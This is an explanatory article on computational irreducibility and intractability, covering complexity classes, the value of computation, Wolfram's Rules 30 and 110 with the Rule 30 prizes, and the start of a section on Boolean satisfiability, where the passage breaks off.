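# Computational irreducibility and intractability: problems whose answers are determined by known data but costly to compute

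## When the data settle the answer but nobody can read it off

Computational irreducibility and computational intractability are two ways an answer can be hard to work out even though the known facts determine it. The physicist and software developer Stephen Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible when nobody can find its outcome with substantially less work than running the process itself. In complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much time and memory problems take to solve, a problem is intractable when solving it takes so many steps that even the fastest machines cannot handle inputs of modest size.

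When will this atom of carbon-14 decay? What do the four hundred figures in this column add up to? Which prime numbers multiply to give this 300-digit number?

Even someone who knew all of physics could not work out when the carbon-14 atom will decay, however long they thought about it. Carbon-14 has a half-life of about 5,700 years, so the atom has an even chance of decaying within that time, and simple arithmetic gives the probability that it will decay tomorrow or within the next century. But on the standard reading of quantum mechanics, nothing about the atom today determines the date. On some rival readings something does, but nobody can measure it.

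Adding up a column of figures with a pencil takes perhaps half an hour. The total is unknown beforehand, but nobody would call it a mystery.

The 300-digit number is like the column, though it looks like the atom. Every whole number above one breaks down into primes in exactly one way, so the number's digits completely determine its factors. Finding them is very hard when the number is the product of two primes of about 150 digits each. Weis (2026), in *RSA-896*, printed the two factors of a 270-digit number, which he had found with the AI model Claude. Eisele (2026), in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*, says the work took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, equivalent to one graphics processor running for thirty years. Factoring a number thirty digits longer would take far more than ordinary effort, though a very determined effort might succeed.

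### The unlimited reasoner

A problem is *computation-limited* if a reasoner with exactly the same data as the person asking, and able to carry out any amount of computation instantly, would know the answer. If she would not, the problem is *information-limited*, and no amount of computation on those data will help. The date of the decay is information-limited, while the total and the factors are computation-limited. The factors also belong to a narrower class of *determined-but-costly* problems, which are computation-limited problems whose known solution methods take so much computation that the answer is often out of reach in practice.

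Whether a question is information-limited depends on the available data, so it can change. If a coffee stain hides one figure in the column, the total becomes information-limited, and neither the clerk nor the unlimited reasoner can work it out. If someone then finds the receipt, both can compute the total again. The wording of the question also matters. The unlimited reasoner cannot name the date of the decay, but she and everyone else can quickly calculate the probability of a decay within ten years. Many real questions are mixed. In a chaotic system such as the atmosphere, tiny measurement errors grow until they make the forecast useless, so a process can follow exact laws and still be information-limited a few weeks ahead.

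In chess, the rules and the position on the board are data that together determine whether White can force a win, so the question is computation-limited. A complete table of positions with their true values would answer it immediately, but nobody can build a table that large. *The Structure of Opacity* (2025), an essay on the questions that even a vastly better mind could not answer, uses chess to show how hard it can be to avoid the computation, even in a world that people invented. It cites a neural network with 270 million parameters, which researchers at DeepMind trained on the evaluations of the chess program Stockfish 16. The network reaches a rating near 2900 in fast online games without looking ahead, but it is still weaker than Stockfish 16, which does look ahead.

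The same essay sorts questions more finely than the test does, by whether they need a missing idea, more resources, data that nobody recorded, a choice between values, or a simulation that nobody can shorten. The unlimited reasoner could find the missing idea as easily as she could run the long simulation, since she could try every possible proof. She could answer only some of the questions that need more resources, because the essay counts better instruments and larger datasets as resources along with computer time, and she has only the computer time. The finer sorting is more useful for deciding what to do next. The coarser one has the advantage that a question's place in it does not depend on how clever anyone has been so far.

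Whether an answer counts as determined but hard to compute depends on the methods people know, so a new method can remove the label. According to a note in the essay, "no shortcut known" usually describes the current state of knowledge and doesn't establish that no shortcut exists. No general procedure decides whether a given process has a faster route to its result, and proofs that no faster route exists are among the hardest in mathematics.

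Aaronson (2011) argues in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* that even when something is computable, how efficiently it can be computed matters to philosophy. One of his topics is the problem of logical omniscience. In standard formal models of knowledge, a person knows every logical consequence of what she knows. Anyone who has read the 300-digit number and knows arithmetic would therefore already know its factors, which is true only of a reasoner with unlimited computing power.

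### How the work grows

How far a real reasoner falls short depends on how fast the work grows with the size of the question. Complexity theorists measure *input size*, written n, by how much writing it takes to state the problem. For the column, n is roughly the number of figures. For factoring, n is the number of digits, not the value of the number. The obvious way to factor a number is to divide it by 2, 3, 5 and so on up to its square root. For a 10-digit number, that means at most 100,000 divisions, which a computer can do almost instantly. Every two extra digits multiply that limit by ten, so at 300 digits it is about 10¹⁵⁰.

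An algorithm runs in *polynomial time* if its running time grows like a fixed power of n, such as n² or n³, and in *exponential time* if it grows like a constant raised to the power n, such as 2ⁿ. The Kurzweil Library's *How computational complexity will revolutionize philosophy* divides the possible growth rates into these two classes, but some lie in between. In October 2026 OpenAI published an algorithm with such a running time for 3-SAT, a standard problem about making a logical formula true. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow writes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, that for large n the bound is below every exponential but far above every polynomial.

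**P** is the class of yes-or-no problems that some method solves in polynomial time. Deciding whether a column of n numbers adds up to more than 10,000 is in P, because summing them takes n − 1 additions.

A small change to the question gives a member of **NP**. Ask whether some of the figures in a column add up to exactly 122. With the figures 14, 23, 31, 46, 58 and 77 there are 2⁶ = 64 selections to try, counting the empty one, and a single one of them works: 14 + 31 + 77. Whoever finds it can convince anyone else with two additions. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems of this sort, where a checker can confirm a proposed solution in polynomial time, whether or not anyone can find one that quickly. Computer scientists call this problem Subset Sum. Each further figure doubles the number of selections, so a column of four hundred has about 10¹²⁰ of them. (If the figures are small whole numbers,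 a running list of the totals reached so far gives the answer quickly. The hard cases have figures with many digits.)

A problem is **NP-hard** if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP, so a fast method for it would give a fast method for them all. Subset Sum is NP-hard. So is finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other, given the whole map of friendships, a task Fortnow describes in a later post, *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026). Checking a proposed group means looking up 44,850 pairs. But even a million users form more than 10¹¹⁸⁵ groups of 300, and Fortnow writes that nobody knows an algorithm significantly faster than trying them all. Colouring a map with three colours and finding the shortest tour of a list of cities are problems of the same kind, as are tens of thousands of others. Each can be translated into any of the others, so a fast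 method for one would give fast methods for all.

**PSPACE** is the class of problems that a computer can solve with an amount of memory polynomial in n, however long it takes. Many two-player games give rise to such problems. In Hex, for example, players take turns placing stones on a board, and each tries to connect two opposite sides. A program can find out whether the player to move can force a win on an n × n board by playing one line of moves to the end, backing up, trying the next line, and so on. It has to remember only the current line, which has at most n² moves, but the number of lines soon becomes too large for any computer to try them all. A yes answer to Subset Sum comes with a selection that can be checked quickly, whereas a winning strategy in Hex has to include a reply to everything the opponent might do, and nobody knows a short way to write that down in general. Every problem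 in NP is also in PSPACE, since a program can try the candidate solutions one by one and reuse the same memory.

Nobody has proved that any problem in NP lies outside P. Fortnow believes that some do, but notes that his belief is not a proof, and he still described the question as open on 3 December 2026. By then, AI systems had settled an algebraic analogue, about which formulas a computer can evaluate with few additions and multiplications. But Fortnow explains in *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that the result supplies no technique for separating the traditional classes, and that P versus NP remains "far out of reach for man or machine".

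Settling whether P equals NP might change less in practice than the question's fame suggests. Fortnow points out that P could equal NP through an algorithm too slow for anyone to use, and that P could differ from NP while existing programs cope well with the problems people care about, because the classes describe the *worst case*, the hardest inputs of each size. The friendship example shows how loosely these classes match practical difficulty. Trying every group of 300 among n users takes about n³⁰⁰ steps, which is officially polynomial as long as the 300 stays fixed. The problem counts as NP-hard only because its formal version lets the size of the group grow with the network.

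### What a larger budget reaches

A *cost curve* shows how much computation a problem takes at each size. Its inverse, the *returns curve*, shows the largest problem that a given amount of computation can solve. If the computation required climbs steeply with size, the returns curve flattens early.

Suppose a search on a problem of size n takes 2ⁿ steps and a machine performs 10¹⁸ steps a second. In a year, or about 3.16 × 10⁷ seconds, the machine performs 3.16 × 10²⁵ steps. That is enough for a problem of size 84, which takes 1.9 × 10²⁵ steps, but not for one of size 85, which takes 3.9 × 10²⁵. With a thousand times more computation, the limit rises to 94, because a thousand is roughly 2¹⁰. If the number of steps grew with n at a different rate, the same two amounts of computation would give very different limits.

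| Cost in steps | Largest n in a year | Largest n with 1,000 times more computation |
|---|---|---|
| n² | 5.6 trillion | 178 trillion |
| n³ | 316 million | 3.2 billion |
| 2^(n/2) | 169 | 189 |
| 2ⁿ | 84 | 94 |

When the cost is a power of n, a larger budget *multiplies* the reach. When the cost is exponential, it *adds* to it.

The table includes a row for 2^(n/2) because the best algorithms for Subset Sum take roughly that many steps, according to Fortnow. They split the column into two halves, list every total that each half can produce, sort the lists, and look for a pair that adds up to the target. Each list has 2^(n/2) entries, where the full search has 2ⁿ. Halving the exponent raises the largest n within reach from 84 to 169. Getting the same result from hardware alone would take about 4 × 10²⁵ times as much computation. The table counts only steps, though, and a machine that kept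 both lists in full would run out of memory long before n = 169.

An exponential search also yields little before it finishes. If only one of 2⁹⁴ selections is correct, the machine has about one chance in six hundred of finding it in the first year. In other problems, such as finding a short delivery route, a search will find a passable answer early and better ones later, so more computation improves the answer instead of making a larger problem solvable.

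### When an answer is worth its price

Whether more computation is worthwhile depends on what is at stake in the answer. In 1966, Ronald Howard of Stanford worked out how to make the corresponding calculation for data, which *The Value of Information in War* illustrates with an umbrella. If there is a 10% chance of heavy rain that would ruin a $500 suit, going out without an umbrella carries an expected loss of $50, so buying an umbrella for $20 is the better bet.

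Now suppose the owner of the suit can buy a perfect forecast. He then needs the umbrella only when the forecast is for rain, which happens one time in ten. His expected spending on the umbrella falls from 20 dollars to 2, so the forecast is worth 18 dollars before subtracting its price. The *value of information* is this expected gain in the quality of the decision, minus what the information costs. If the forecast costs 5 dollars, its value is 13 dollars. If it costs 25, he should ignore it and buy the umbrella.

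The *value of computation* is the same quantity, with a calculation in place of the forecast. Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman use it in *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources* (1989) to control how much effort a program puts into a problem before it acts or turns to something else, and they describe an application in high-stakes medicine. In the suit example, the rain could instead come from an art installation that drops artificial rain on a city square, following a published program from a published starting state. The suit's owner will cross the square at noon tomorrow and, based on past days, puts the chance of a soaking at 10%. He could find out for certain by running the program forward to noon. As before, the run is worth 18 dollars before costs, so he should buy it if the computer time costs 12 dollars but not if it costs 24.

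Even when the full run costs 24 dollars, a smaller computation may be worth buying. Suppose that for 4 dollars he can have a quick analysis of the program, which has a 60% chance of proving that the square will be dry at noon and otherwise leaves the question open. If the analysis produces a proof, he doesn't need the umbrella. If it doesn't, the chance of a soaking rises from 10% to 25%, because the original 10% all falls within the remaining 40% of cases, and he buys the umbrella. The analysis cuts his expected spending on the umbrella from 20 dollars to 8, a saving of 12 dollars for a fee of 4. After a failed analysis, the full run would cut that spending from 20 dollars to 5, a saving of 15 dollars for a fee of 24, so he should buy the umbrella without it.

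Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald built a theory of such decisions in their book *Do the Right Thing* (1991). *Rational Metareasoning* (Liu, 1999), a summary of one of its chapters, lists two situations in which computing is pointless: the time spent outweighs the gain, or the result cannot change the decision. The second is easier to overlook. The umbrella is worth buying whenever the chance of a soaking exceeds 4% (20 dollars divided by 500), so an analysis that could only shift the estimate from 10% to somewhere between 6% and 15% would not change the decision.

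The owner of the suit does the same calculation for real rain and artificial rain, but the unlimited reasoner does not. She would pay up to 18 dollars for the forecast of real rain, like anyone else, but nothing for a run of the program. Once she had read the program and its starting state, her chance of artificial rain, rather than being 10%, was either 0 or 1.

Everyone else has to compare what the answer is worth with what it costs to compute. Suppose the complete run costs one cent for a program of size 40, and the cost doubles with each unit of size. The run costs 10.24 dollars at size 50 and 20.48 dollars at size 51, so with the answer worth 18 dollars, the largest program worth running has size 50. If the suit and the umbrella both cost a thousand times more, the answer is worth 18,000 dollars, and the limit rises to size 60.

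## Rule 30 and Rule 110: simple programs that seem to have no shortcut

An elementary cellular automaton is a very simple program that works on a row of cells, each black (1) or white (0). A fixed rule determines the colour of each cell in the next row from three cells in the current row, the one directly above it and that cell's two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible colour combinations, and a rule assigns black or white to each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules. Wolfram, who began a systematic survey of them in the early 1980s, numbers each rule by reading its eight outputs as a binary number.

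For the combinations 111, 110, 101, 100, 011, 010, 001 and 000, Rule 30 gives 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1 and 0. Together these digits form 00011110, which is binary for 30. In words, if the cell above and to the left is white, the new cell is black unless the other two are both white. If the cell above and to the left is black, the new cell is black only when the other two are both white.

Start with one black cell in an endless white row. The cell directly below it has white to its upper left and black above, so it turns black. Its right-hand neighbour has black to its upper left and white in the other two places, so it turns black as well, and so does the neighbour on the left. In the row after that, the middle cell has black in all three places above it and turns white. Seven steps give this triangle:

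```
              1
            1 1 1
          1 1 0 0 1
        1 1 0 1 1 1 1
      1 1 0 0 1 0 0 0 1
    1 1 0 1 1 1 1 0 1 1 1
  1 1 0 0 1 0 0 0 0 1 0 0 1
1 1 0 1 1 1 1 0 0 1 1 1 1 1 1
```

The middle column begins 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0. The unlimited reasoner of the previous section could name its trillionth entry as soon as she had read the rule. As far as anyone knows, everyone else has to compute the triangle row by row. Each row is two cells longer than the last, so reaching row n takes about n² cell updates. Wolfram (2019), in *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes*, computed the first 100,000 entries in under 0.4 seconds on his desktop computer. A billion entries is ten thousand times as many and would take about a hundred million times as long, or about fifteen months on the same machine.

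Rule 90 has a *shortcut*, a method that reaches the same answer with far less computation than running the rule, although it looks no harder or easier on paper. A new cell is black when exactly one of the cells to its upper left and upper right is black, regardless of the cell directly above. In Pascal's triangle, each number is the sum of the two above it, and that sum is odd when exactly one of the two is odd. From a single black cell, Rule 90 therefore draws Pascal's triangle with odd numbers black and even numbers white.

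The cell x places to the right of the centre in row n is black if the binomial coefficient "n choose k" is odd, where k = (n + x)/2. (If n + x is odd, the cell is white.) Checking this doesn't require computing the coefficient, because it is odd exactly when n has a 1 in every binary place where k has one. For a cell in row 1,000, this means comparing ten pairs of digits instead of making about a million cell updates. For the cell 40 places to the right in that row, k is 520, or 1000001000 in binary, and n is 1111101000, so the cell is black. Two places further along, k is 521, which ends in a 1 where n ends in a 0, so the cell is white.

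Rule 150, an even closer relative of Rule 30, also has a shortcut. If p, q and r are the three cells above a new cell, from left to right, Rule 30 sets the new cell to p + q + r + qr modulo 2. Rule 150 omits the term qr, and Wolfram notes that traditional mathematics supplies a complete algebraic theory for it. For example, one column away from the centre, the nth entry (counting the starting row as the first) is black when n written in binary ends in an odd number of zeros. In Rules 90 and 150, the pattern that grows from two black cells is the sum, modulo 2, of the patterns that each would grow alone. Rule 30 lacks this property because of the term qr, and nobody has found another property that provides a shortcut.

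### Wolfram's thesis

In *Undecidability and Intractability in Theoretical Physics* (1985), Wolfram observed that anyone can calculate the behaviour of a physical system by simulating every step. For a single planet orbiting a star, a formula gives the position on any date directly, but he conjectured that most systems have no such formula. He developed this idea into the thesis of computational irreducibility in *A New Kind of Science* (2002). MathWorld's *Computational Irreducibility* points out that a faster computer finishes the simulation sooner but still has to work through every step.

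In this thesis, Wolfram sorts systems by how their behaviour looks. He holds that systems with obviously simple behaviour, meaning repetitive or nested like Rule 90's triangle, always have a shortcut, and that practically all others have none, except those built specially to look complicated.

He derives this from a broader claim, the *principle of computational equivalence*. According to the book's online edition, Wolfram Science, almost all "processes that are not obviously simple can be viewed as computations of equivalent sophistication". On this view, there is essentially one highest level of sophistication, and nearly everything that is not plainly simple reaches it. A physicist with a computer and the turbulent fluid she studies are both at that level, so she cannot expect to predict the fluid's behavior faster than it unfolds.

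The weak point is inferring how fast a computation can be done from how sophisticated it is. Two machines can be capable of exactly the same computations even if one takes a minute to do a job that takes the other a century. Showing that no shortcut exists requires proving a lower bound on the time needed.

### Some computations provably cannot be shortened

Complexity theorists have proved such bounds for certain problems. The *time hierarchy theorem* means that computers can solve more problems given more time. Zwirn and Delahaye use it in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* (2011) to show, for example, that some problems can be solved in about n²(log n)² steps but always take more than n², whatever the method.

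The proof constructs a program D whose input is the text of a program P, of length n. D runs P on P's own text for n² steps and, if P produces an answer in that time, gives the opposite answer. Suppose some program Q always gave the same answers as D within n² steps. Given Q's text, D would give the opposite of Q's answer, which contradicts the assumption that they always agree. D itself needs somewhat more than n² steps because it has to simulate P and count the steps, and the logarithms in the time bound allow for this.

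The theorem establishes that irreducibility is a coherent idea and that some computations cannot be done faster, however clever the method. But its proof relies on a program constructed to disagree with every faster program. Rule 30 was not designed that way, so the proof does not apply to it.

### Rule 110 can run any program

More is known about Rule 110. Under this rule, a white cell turns black if its right-hand neighbour is black, and a black cell turns white if both its neighbours are black (Cook 2009, *A Concrete View of Rule 110 Computation*). The resulting patterns contain recognisable small structures, and by 1985 Wolfram suspected that these could be arranged into a computer. In 1991 he gave the problem to a young assistant, Matthew Cook. According to the historical notes on Wolfram Science, Cook became convinced after a few months that nobody would ever prove it, but Wolfram insisted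 that he continue. Cook then developed a computer-aided design system for working with these structures, which led him to a proof in 1994.

He proved that Rule 110 is *universal*, meaning that for any Turing machine there is a starting row from which Rule 110 carries out that machine's computation. A Turing machine is the standard idealised computer, which reads and writes symbols one at a time on an endless tape. The middle of the starting row encodes a program and its data, with one pattern repeating forever to the left and another to the right.

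The proof uses a chain of systems, each of which can simulate the one before it. *Tag systems* can simulate any Turing machine. A tag system works on a string of letters. At each step it reads the first letter, adds a fixed string for that letter at the end, and deletes the first two letters. For example, if the string for a is bc, the string for b is a and the string for c is aaa, then aaa becomes abc, then cbc, caaa and aaaaa. A variant called a cyclic tag system can simulate tag systems, and Cook showed how to make Rule 110 simulate cyclic tag systems.

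Because Rule 110 is universal, no program can decide, for every starting row, whether the rule will ever produce a given pattern, just as no program can decide whether an arbitrary computer program will eventually stop. But universality alone does not rule out shortcuts over a finite number of steps. In the original construction, Rule 110 took exponentially more steps than the Turing machine it simulated, so anyone who recognised the encoding could have got the answer exponentially sooner by running the Turing machine directly.

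Neary and Woods (2006), in *P-completeness of Cellular Automaton Rule 110*, removed that exponential gap by showing that Rule 110 can simulate a Turing machine with only a polynomial slowdown. It follows that predicting Rule 110 is *P-complete*, a term that concerns parallel computing. Some problems can be solved much faster by many processors than by one. For example, 400 processors can add 400 numbers in nine rounds by adding them in pairs, then adding the results in pairs, and so on. **NC** is the class of problems that a polynomial number of processors can solve in a number of rounds bounded by a fixed power of log n, where n is the size of the input. A problem in P is P-complete if every other problem in P reduces to it by a translation that is itself in NC. If predicting Rule 110 were in NC, every problem in P would therefore be in NC too.

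A row of processors, one for each cell, can run a million steps of Rule 110 in a million rounds, where a single processor would need about a million million updates. The theorem makes it unlikely that the number of rounds can be cut further, from a million to a small power of 20, which is roughly the base-2 logarithm of a million. It doesn't rule this out, because nobody has proved that P and NC differ. Neary and Woods (2011), in *The complexity of small universal Turing machines*, say only that researchers widely believe they do. None of the 40 groups of results in theoretical computer science that Fortnow (2026) listed in October, in *OpenAI Math Collection*, has the question in its title.

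The result also concerns only the hardest starting rows, those that encode difficult computations, and many others may be easy. Rule 30 has no comparable result. Wolfram expects it to be universal, but its patterns show no obvious parts from which to build a computer, and he sees no way to approach a proof. Even a proof would not settle how hard the middle column is to compute, because universality concerns suitably chosen starting rows and the middle column comes from one particular row.

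### What "no shortcut" would have to mean

Proving that Rule 30 is irreducible requires a definition of irreducibility, and a good one is hard to write. The definition has to concern programs that work for every n, because for any single n the fastest program prints a stored answer. Requiring every such program to go through exactly the same rows as the automaton would be too strict. A program could go through slightly altered copies of the rows and correct only the last, and nobody would call that a shortcut.

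Zwirn and Delahaye deal with both difficulties. Let f(n) be the state after n steps, and let T(n) be the time that the most efficient step-by-step program needs to write out f(1), f(2), …, f(n). Each state then takes T(n)/n on average. They call a program an *approximation* of the simulation if, on its way to f(n), it writes down data r₁, r₂, …, rₙ₋₁ from which a second, fixed program can recover f(1), f(2), …, f(n − 1). The time F(n) needed for each recovery must become negligible compared with T(n)/n as n grows. A process is *computationally irreducible* if every program that computes f(n) for all n is an approximation of the simulation.

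They prove that no program can then be faster than the simulation by more than a constant factor. Suppose a fast program exists. By the definition, it must be an approximation, so one can modify it to pause after each rᵢ, recover f(i) and write it down. The pauses add negligible time in total compared with T(n). The modified program is now a step-by-step simulation, so it needs at least about T(n) steps, and the original program must need about as many.

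Applied literally to whole rows, the definition seems too strict. Suppose a program runs Rule 30 with black and white exchanged and changes only the final row back. It takes no shortcut. But recovering row i means changing all 2i + 1 of its cells, which takes about as much work as computing a row, so the program does not count as an approximation, and its existence would make Rule 30 reducible. This problem does not arise if f(n) is only the middle cell, because the recovery then changes just one cell. Zwirn later revised the definitions in *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy* (2013) to make them more robust.

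Zwirn and Delahaye left open the problem of proving that any explicit process meets their definition. They listed Rule 30, Rule 110, the nth prime and the number 2ⁿ written in base 10 among the candidates. The last of these can't be right. Starting from 2, six squarings reach 2⁶⁴, while doubling takes 63 steps. With fast multiplication, repeated squaring computes 2ⁿ much faster than listing all the powers before it, so 2ⁿ is reducible by their own theorem. In the later paper, Zwirn points out that a program can also skip most of the intermediate powers of 3. He instead offers a less natural candidate, which adds up the kth binary digit of 3ᵏ for every k up to n and reports the first digit of the sum.

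### The Rule 30 prizes

On 1 October 2019 Wolfram offered 30,000 dollars for the answers to three questions about the middle column:

1. Does it always remain non-periodic, or does it eventually start to repeat?
2. Do black and white occur equally often in the long run?
3. Does finding the nth entry take at least on the order of n steps?

On the question of repetition there has been real progress. Rule 30 has the unusual property that it also runs sideways. A cell's colour, together with the colours above it and to the upper right, determines the colour to the upper left. Two neighbouring columns therefore determine the next column to the left, and then the one after that. In 1986 the mathematician Erica Jen used this to show that two columns cannot both become periodic. If two neighbouring columns repeated every p rows from some row onwards, so would all the columns to their left. But a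 column far enough out stays white for more than p of those rows before the triangle reaches it, so it would have to stay white forever, and in fact it turns black when the edge arrives. (The argument also works for two columns that are not neighbours.)

A single column is harder, because it does not determine its neighbour. *Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30* (Condrey, 2026) settled the simplest case, in which the column eventually stays one colour. For any arrangement of cells to the right of the centre, exactly one arrangement to the left keeps the centre the same colour forever. Unless the whole row is white, that left arrangement has infinitely many black cells. If a row has at least one black cell but only finitely many, its centre must therefore change colour at some point. When all the black cells lie within 100 places of the centre, the centre keeps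 its starting colour for at most 102 rows, counting the first.

The proof depends on features specific to Rule 30. Under Rule 90, a white centre cell with one black cell on each side stays white forever, because the effects of the two black cells on it always cancel. Condrey notes that Jen's work had already ruled out a column that stays black, and says the next unsolved case is a column that alternates between two colours. All longer periods are also unsolved.

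The evidence on the balance of colours is Wolfram's count of the first billion entries, which found 500,025,038 black cells and 499,974,962 white ones, a surplus of 50,076 black cells. For a billion tosses of a fair coin, the standard deviation of the surplus is about 31,600, so this one is about 1.6 standard deviations from zero, which is unremarkable. Wolfram also checked blocks of consecutive entries and found that all 4,194,304 possible blocks of length 22 occur before step 59 million.

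The prize question about computational effort comes closest to irreducibility, but a yes answer would still allow a large shortcut. The question is whether finding the nth entry requires at least on the order of n steps, whereas running the rule takes about n² updates. A method that took n^1.1 steps would find the billionth entry in about 8 billion steps instead of 10¹⁸ updates, and the answer could still be yes. In 2019 Wolfram knew of no method whose number of steps grew as a lower power of n than n². According to *Diagonal Bases and Diagonal Periods of Elementary Cellular Automata* (2026), any improvement below n² would already be of interest.

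One narrow kind of shortcut would be a machine with a fixed number of internal states that reads the binary digits of n from last to first and then reports the colour of the nth entry. Four states are enough for the column next to the centre in Rule 150, since the machine only has to track whether the number of final zeros is odd or even. For the middle column of Rule 30, *Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135* (2026) derives from the first 131,072 entries that such a machine would need at least 8,191 states. A machine that large, or one with a working memory, remains possible.

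A yes to the question about effort would imply a yes to the one about repetition, because if the middle column did repeat, anyone who knew its period could find the nth cell by dividing n by the period and looking up the remainder. In October 2026, seven years after the announcement, Wolfram · Collatz · Mahler's *Rule 30*, a website on the problem, listed all three questions as open.

### Predictable features of Rules 30 and 110

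Even a system with no overall shortcut can have features that are easy to predict, which Wolfram calls pockets of computational reducibility. Rule 30 has several. In the triangle above, count the run of 1s at the right-hand end of each row. The lengths are 1, 3, 1, 4, 1, 3, 1, 6, and they continue 1, 3, 1, 4, 1, 3, 1, 7. Rowland (2006), in *Local Nested Structure in Rule 30*, proved that this sequence is nested and never becomes periodic. If the starting row counts as row 1, every odd row has a run of 1, every row that is twice an odd number has a run of 3, and so on up the powers of 2. Anybody can write down the run in row 1,000,002 without knowing anything about the rows before it. (It is 3.)

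The left side of the triangle has a different kind of order. Lines of cells parallel to the left edge settle into short repeating patterns, which appear as stripes. Wolfram · Collatz · Mahler reports measurements over 524,288 rows in which the boundary of the striped region moves outwards by an average of 0.244 cells per row. Skipping the stripes would save someone computing a distant middle cell roughly 30 per cent of the updates, but the number of updates would still grow like n². Neither kind of order extends to the middle column. The lines parallel to the right edge all repeat too, but the 54th repeats only every 4,194,304 rows, and the nth entry of the middle column lies about n lines in.

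The physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld looked for predictable features more systematically in 2004, by *coarse-graining*. They grouped the cells into blocks and replaced each block with a single cell, using a fixed recipe. If the recipe is well chosen, the coarse picture follows its own cellular automaton rule, which may be much easier to predict than the original. In Rule 90, for example, each cell's value after two steps depends only on the starting values of the cells two places to its left and right. Keeping every second cell of every second row therefore produces Rule 90 again at half the scale.

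As MathWorld reports, Israeli and Goldenfeld found that even Rule 110, which can run any program, has predictable coarse-grained versions. A deliberately simple example shows how this is possible. Under Rule 110, the sequence 01010 can never appear after the starting row. Its middle 0 needs 111, 100 or 000 above it, and each of these forces one of the other four cells to have the wrong value. If we divide each row into blocks of five cells and paint a block black when it reads 01010 and white otherwise, every block is white from the second row on, whatever program Rule 110 is running, so the coarse picture keeps none of the information the program uses.

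Useful coarse-graining recipes keep more than that, but they all lose detail, so the coarse forecast is the answer to a different question. Zwirn lists Rule 30 among the automata that seem impossible to coarse-grain.

Wolfram has also tried neural networks, which might find regularities that people miss. In 2019 he reported that he had tried and failed to find one that would compute Rule 30's middle column. For a 2024 essay, *Can AI Solve Science?*, he trained networks to predict the behaviour of cellular automata and found that they predicted simple behaviour well and complicated behaviour poorly. His thesis would lead one to expect this result, but so would the existence of shortcuts that this kind of training does not find.

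Mathematical proof can be a better tool for finding pockets of reducibility. MathWorld describes Wolfram's July 2026 argument about software testing: a program can pass every test anyone has run and fail on the next input, but a formal proof can exploit a pocket of reducibility to guarantee a particular property. Condrey's theorem does this for Rule 30, guaranteeing a property of every row of an infinite triangle, although nobody can say what colour the trillionth middle cell is without an enormous computation.

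### How much of the thesis is proved

Critics object that the thesis is unproven and that its provable parts already belong to complexity theory. In his 2002 review of *A New Kind of Science*, Scott Aaronson answered some of the book's questions about complexity with standard techniques from theoretical computer science. The time hierarchy theorem dates from the 1960s, and P-completeness was an established tool long before the book appeared.

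In a note on parallel computing in *A New Kind of Science*, Wolfram writes that he strongly suspects Rules 30 and 110 lie outside NC, but that there is "no way yet known to establish this for certain". In the prize announcement, he wrote that he did not expect a proof soon because almost all the explicit lower bounds anyone has proved are weak, amounting to little more than the time it takes to read the question.

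In complexity theory, the hierarchy theorem proves that some computations resist shortening. Wolfram adds the claim that nearly all complicated-looking computations do, including those that nobody designed to be hard. His main support for this is experimental. He has applied many statistical tests to the middle column of Rule 30 and found no significant departure from randomness.

But a sequence can pass such tests and still have a shortcut. Cryptographers design *pseudorandom* sequences, which follow a fixed rule yet look random to any feasible test, and in some of these designs anyone with the secret key can jump straight to the billionth entry. The tests are evidence against simple statistical regularities in Rule 30, but they don't settle whether it has hidden structure like Rule 90's. A program that computed the middle column faster than n² would show that it does. Proving irreducibility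 would require ruling out every possible program of that kind.

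## Boolean satisfiability: exponential search in theory and in practice

Predicting Rule 30 means following one computation for a very long time. Boolean satisfiability, or SAT, is a search: anyone can check a candidate answer in a moment, but the number of candidates doubles with every variable. The question is whether the variables in a logical formula can take values, true or false, that make the whole formula true. In the standard version, *3-SAT*, the formula is a list of clauses. Each clause joins up to three variables or their negations with "or", and every clause has to hold. Here is one with five clauses:

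1. a or b or c
2. not a, or d, or e
3. not a, or d, or not e
4. not a, or not d, or f
5. not a, or not d, or not f

Six variables have 64 possible assignments, but a little reasoning makes it unnecessary to check most of them. If a is true, clauses 2 and 3 reduce to "d or e" and "d or not e", so d must be true whatever e is. But clauses 4 and 5 reduce to "not d, or f" and "not d, or not f", so d must also be false. Since d can't be both, a must be false. Clauses 2 to 5 then hold, and clause 1 needs only b or c. The answer is yes, and 24 of the 64 assignments work.

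The formula alone determines whether it is satisfiable. A reasoner with unlimited computation would try all 2ⁿ assignments to its n variables and know the answer at once, so satisfiability is purely computation-limited.

### Why so many problems turn into 3-SAT

In 1971 Stephen Cook proved that SAT is *NP-complete*, meaning that it is both in NP and NP-hard. The idea of the proof is easiest to see with a cellular automaton. Under Rule 30, if the three cells above a new cell are black, white and white, the new cell is black. If p, q and r stand for the cells above and s for the new cell, with "true" meaning black, this case becomes the clause "not p, or q, or r, or s". Eight such clauses describe the new cell completely, and a long enough list describes the whole triangle. If we then fix a pattern in the last row and leave the starting row open, the formula is satisfiable exactly when some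 starting row leads to that pattern.

Cook showed that a Boolean formula can describe the run of any program that checks proposed solutions in polynomial time. The formula represents a table in which each row records the computer's memory at one step. Each entry depends on only a few entries in the row above, so a fixed number of clauses can express that dependence. The starting row holds the problem and an unknown proposed solution, and a final clause requires the program to end with "yes". The formula is satisfiable exactly when some proposed solution passes the check. Since the table has only polynomially many entries, a fast method for SAT would give a fast method for every problem in NP.

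Some of these clauses have four or more parts, but a new variable t can split them. "p or q or r or s" becomes "p or q or t" together with "not t, or r, or s". If any of the four is true, some value of t makes both new clauses true. If all four are false, the first clause needs t to be true and the second needs it to be false. The same method can't shorten clauses to two parts. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (John D. Cook, 2026) notes that 2-SAT has a polynomial-time algorithm.

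### Backtracking and clause learning

A backtracking solver picks a variable, gives it a value and works out what follows. If only one unassigned variable can still make a clause true, the solver gives it the value that does so. When it meets a contradiction, it undoes its latest choice and tries the other value.

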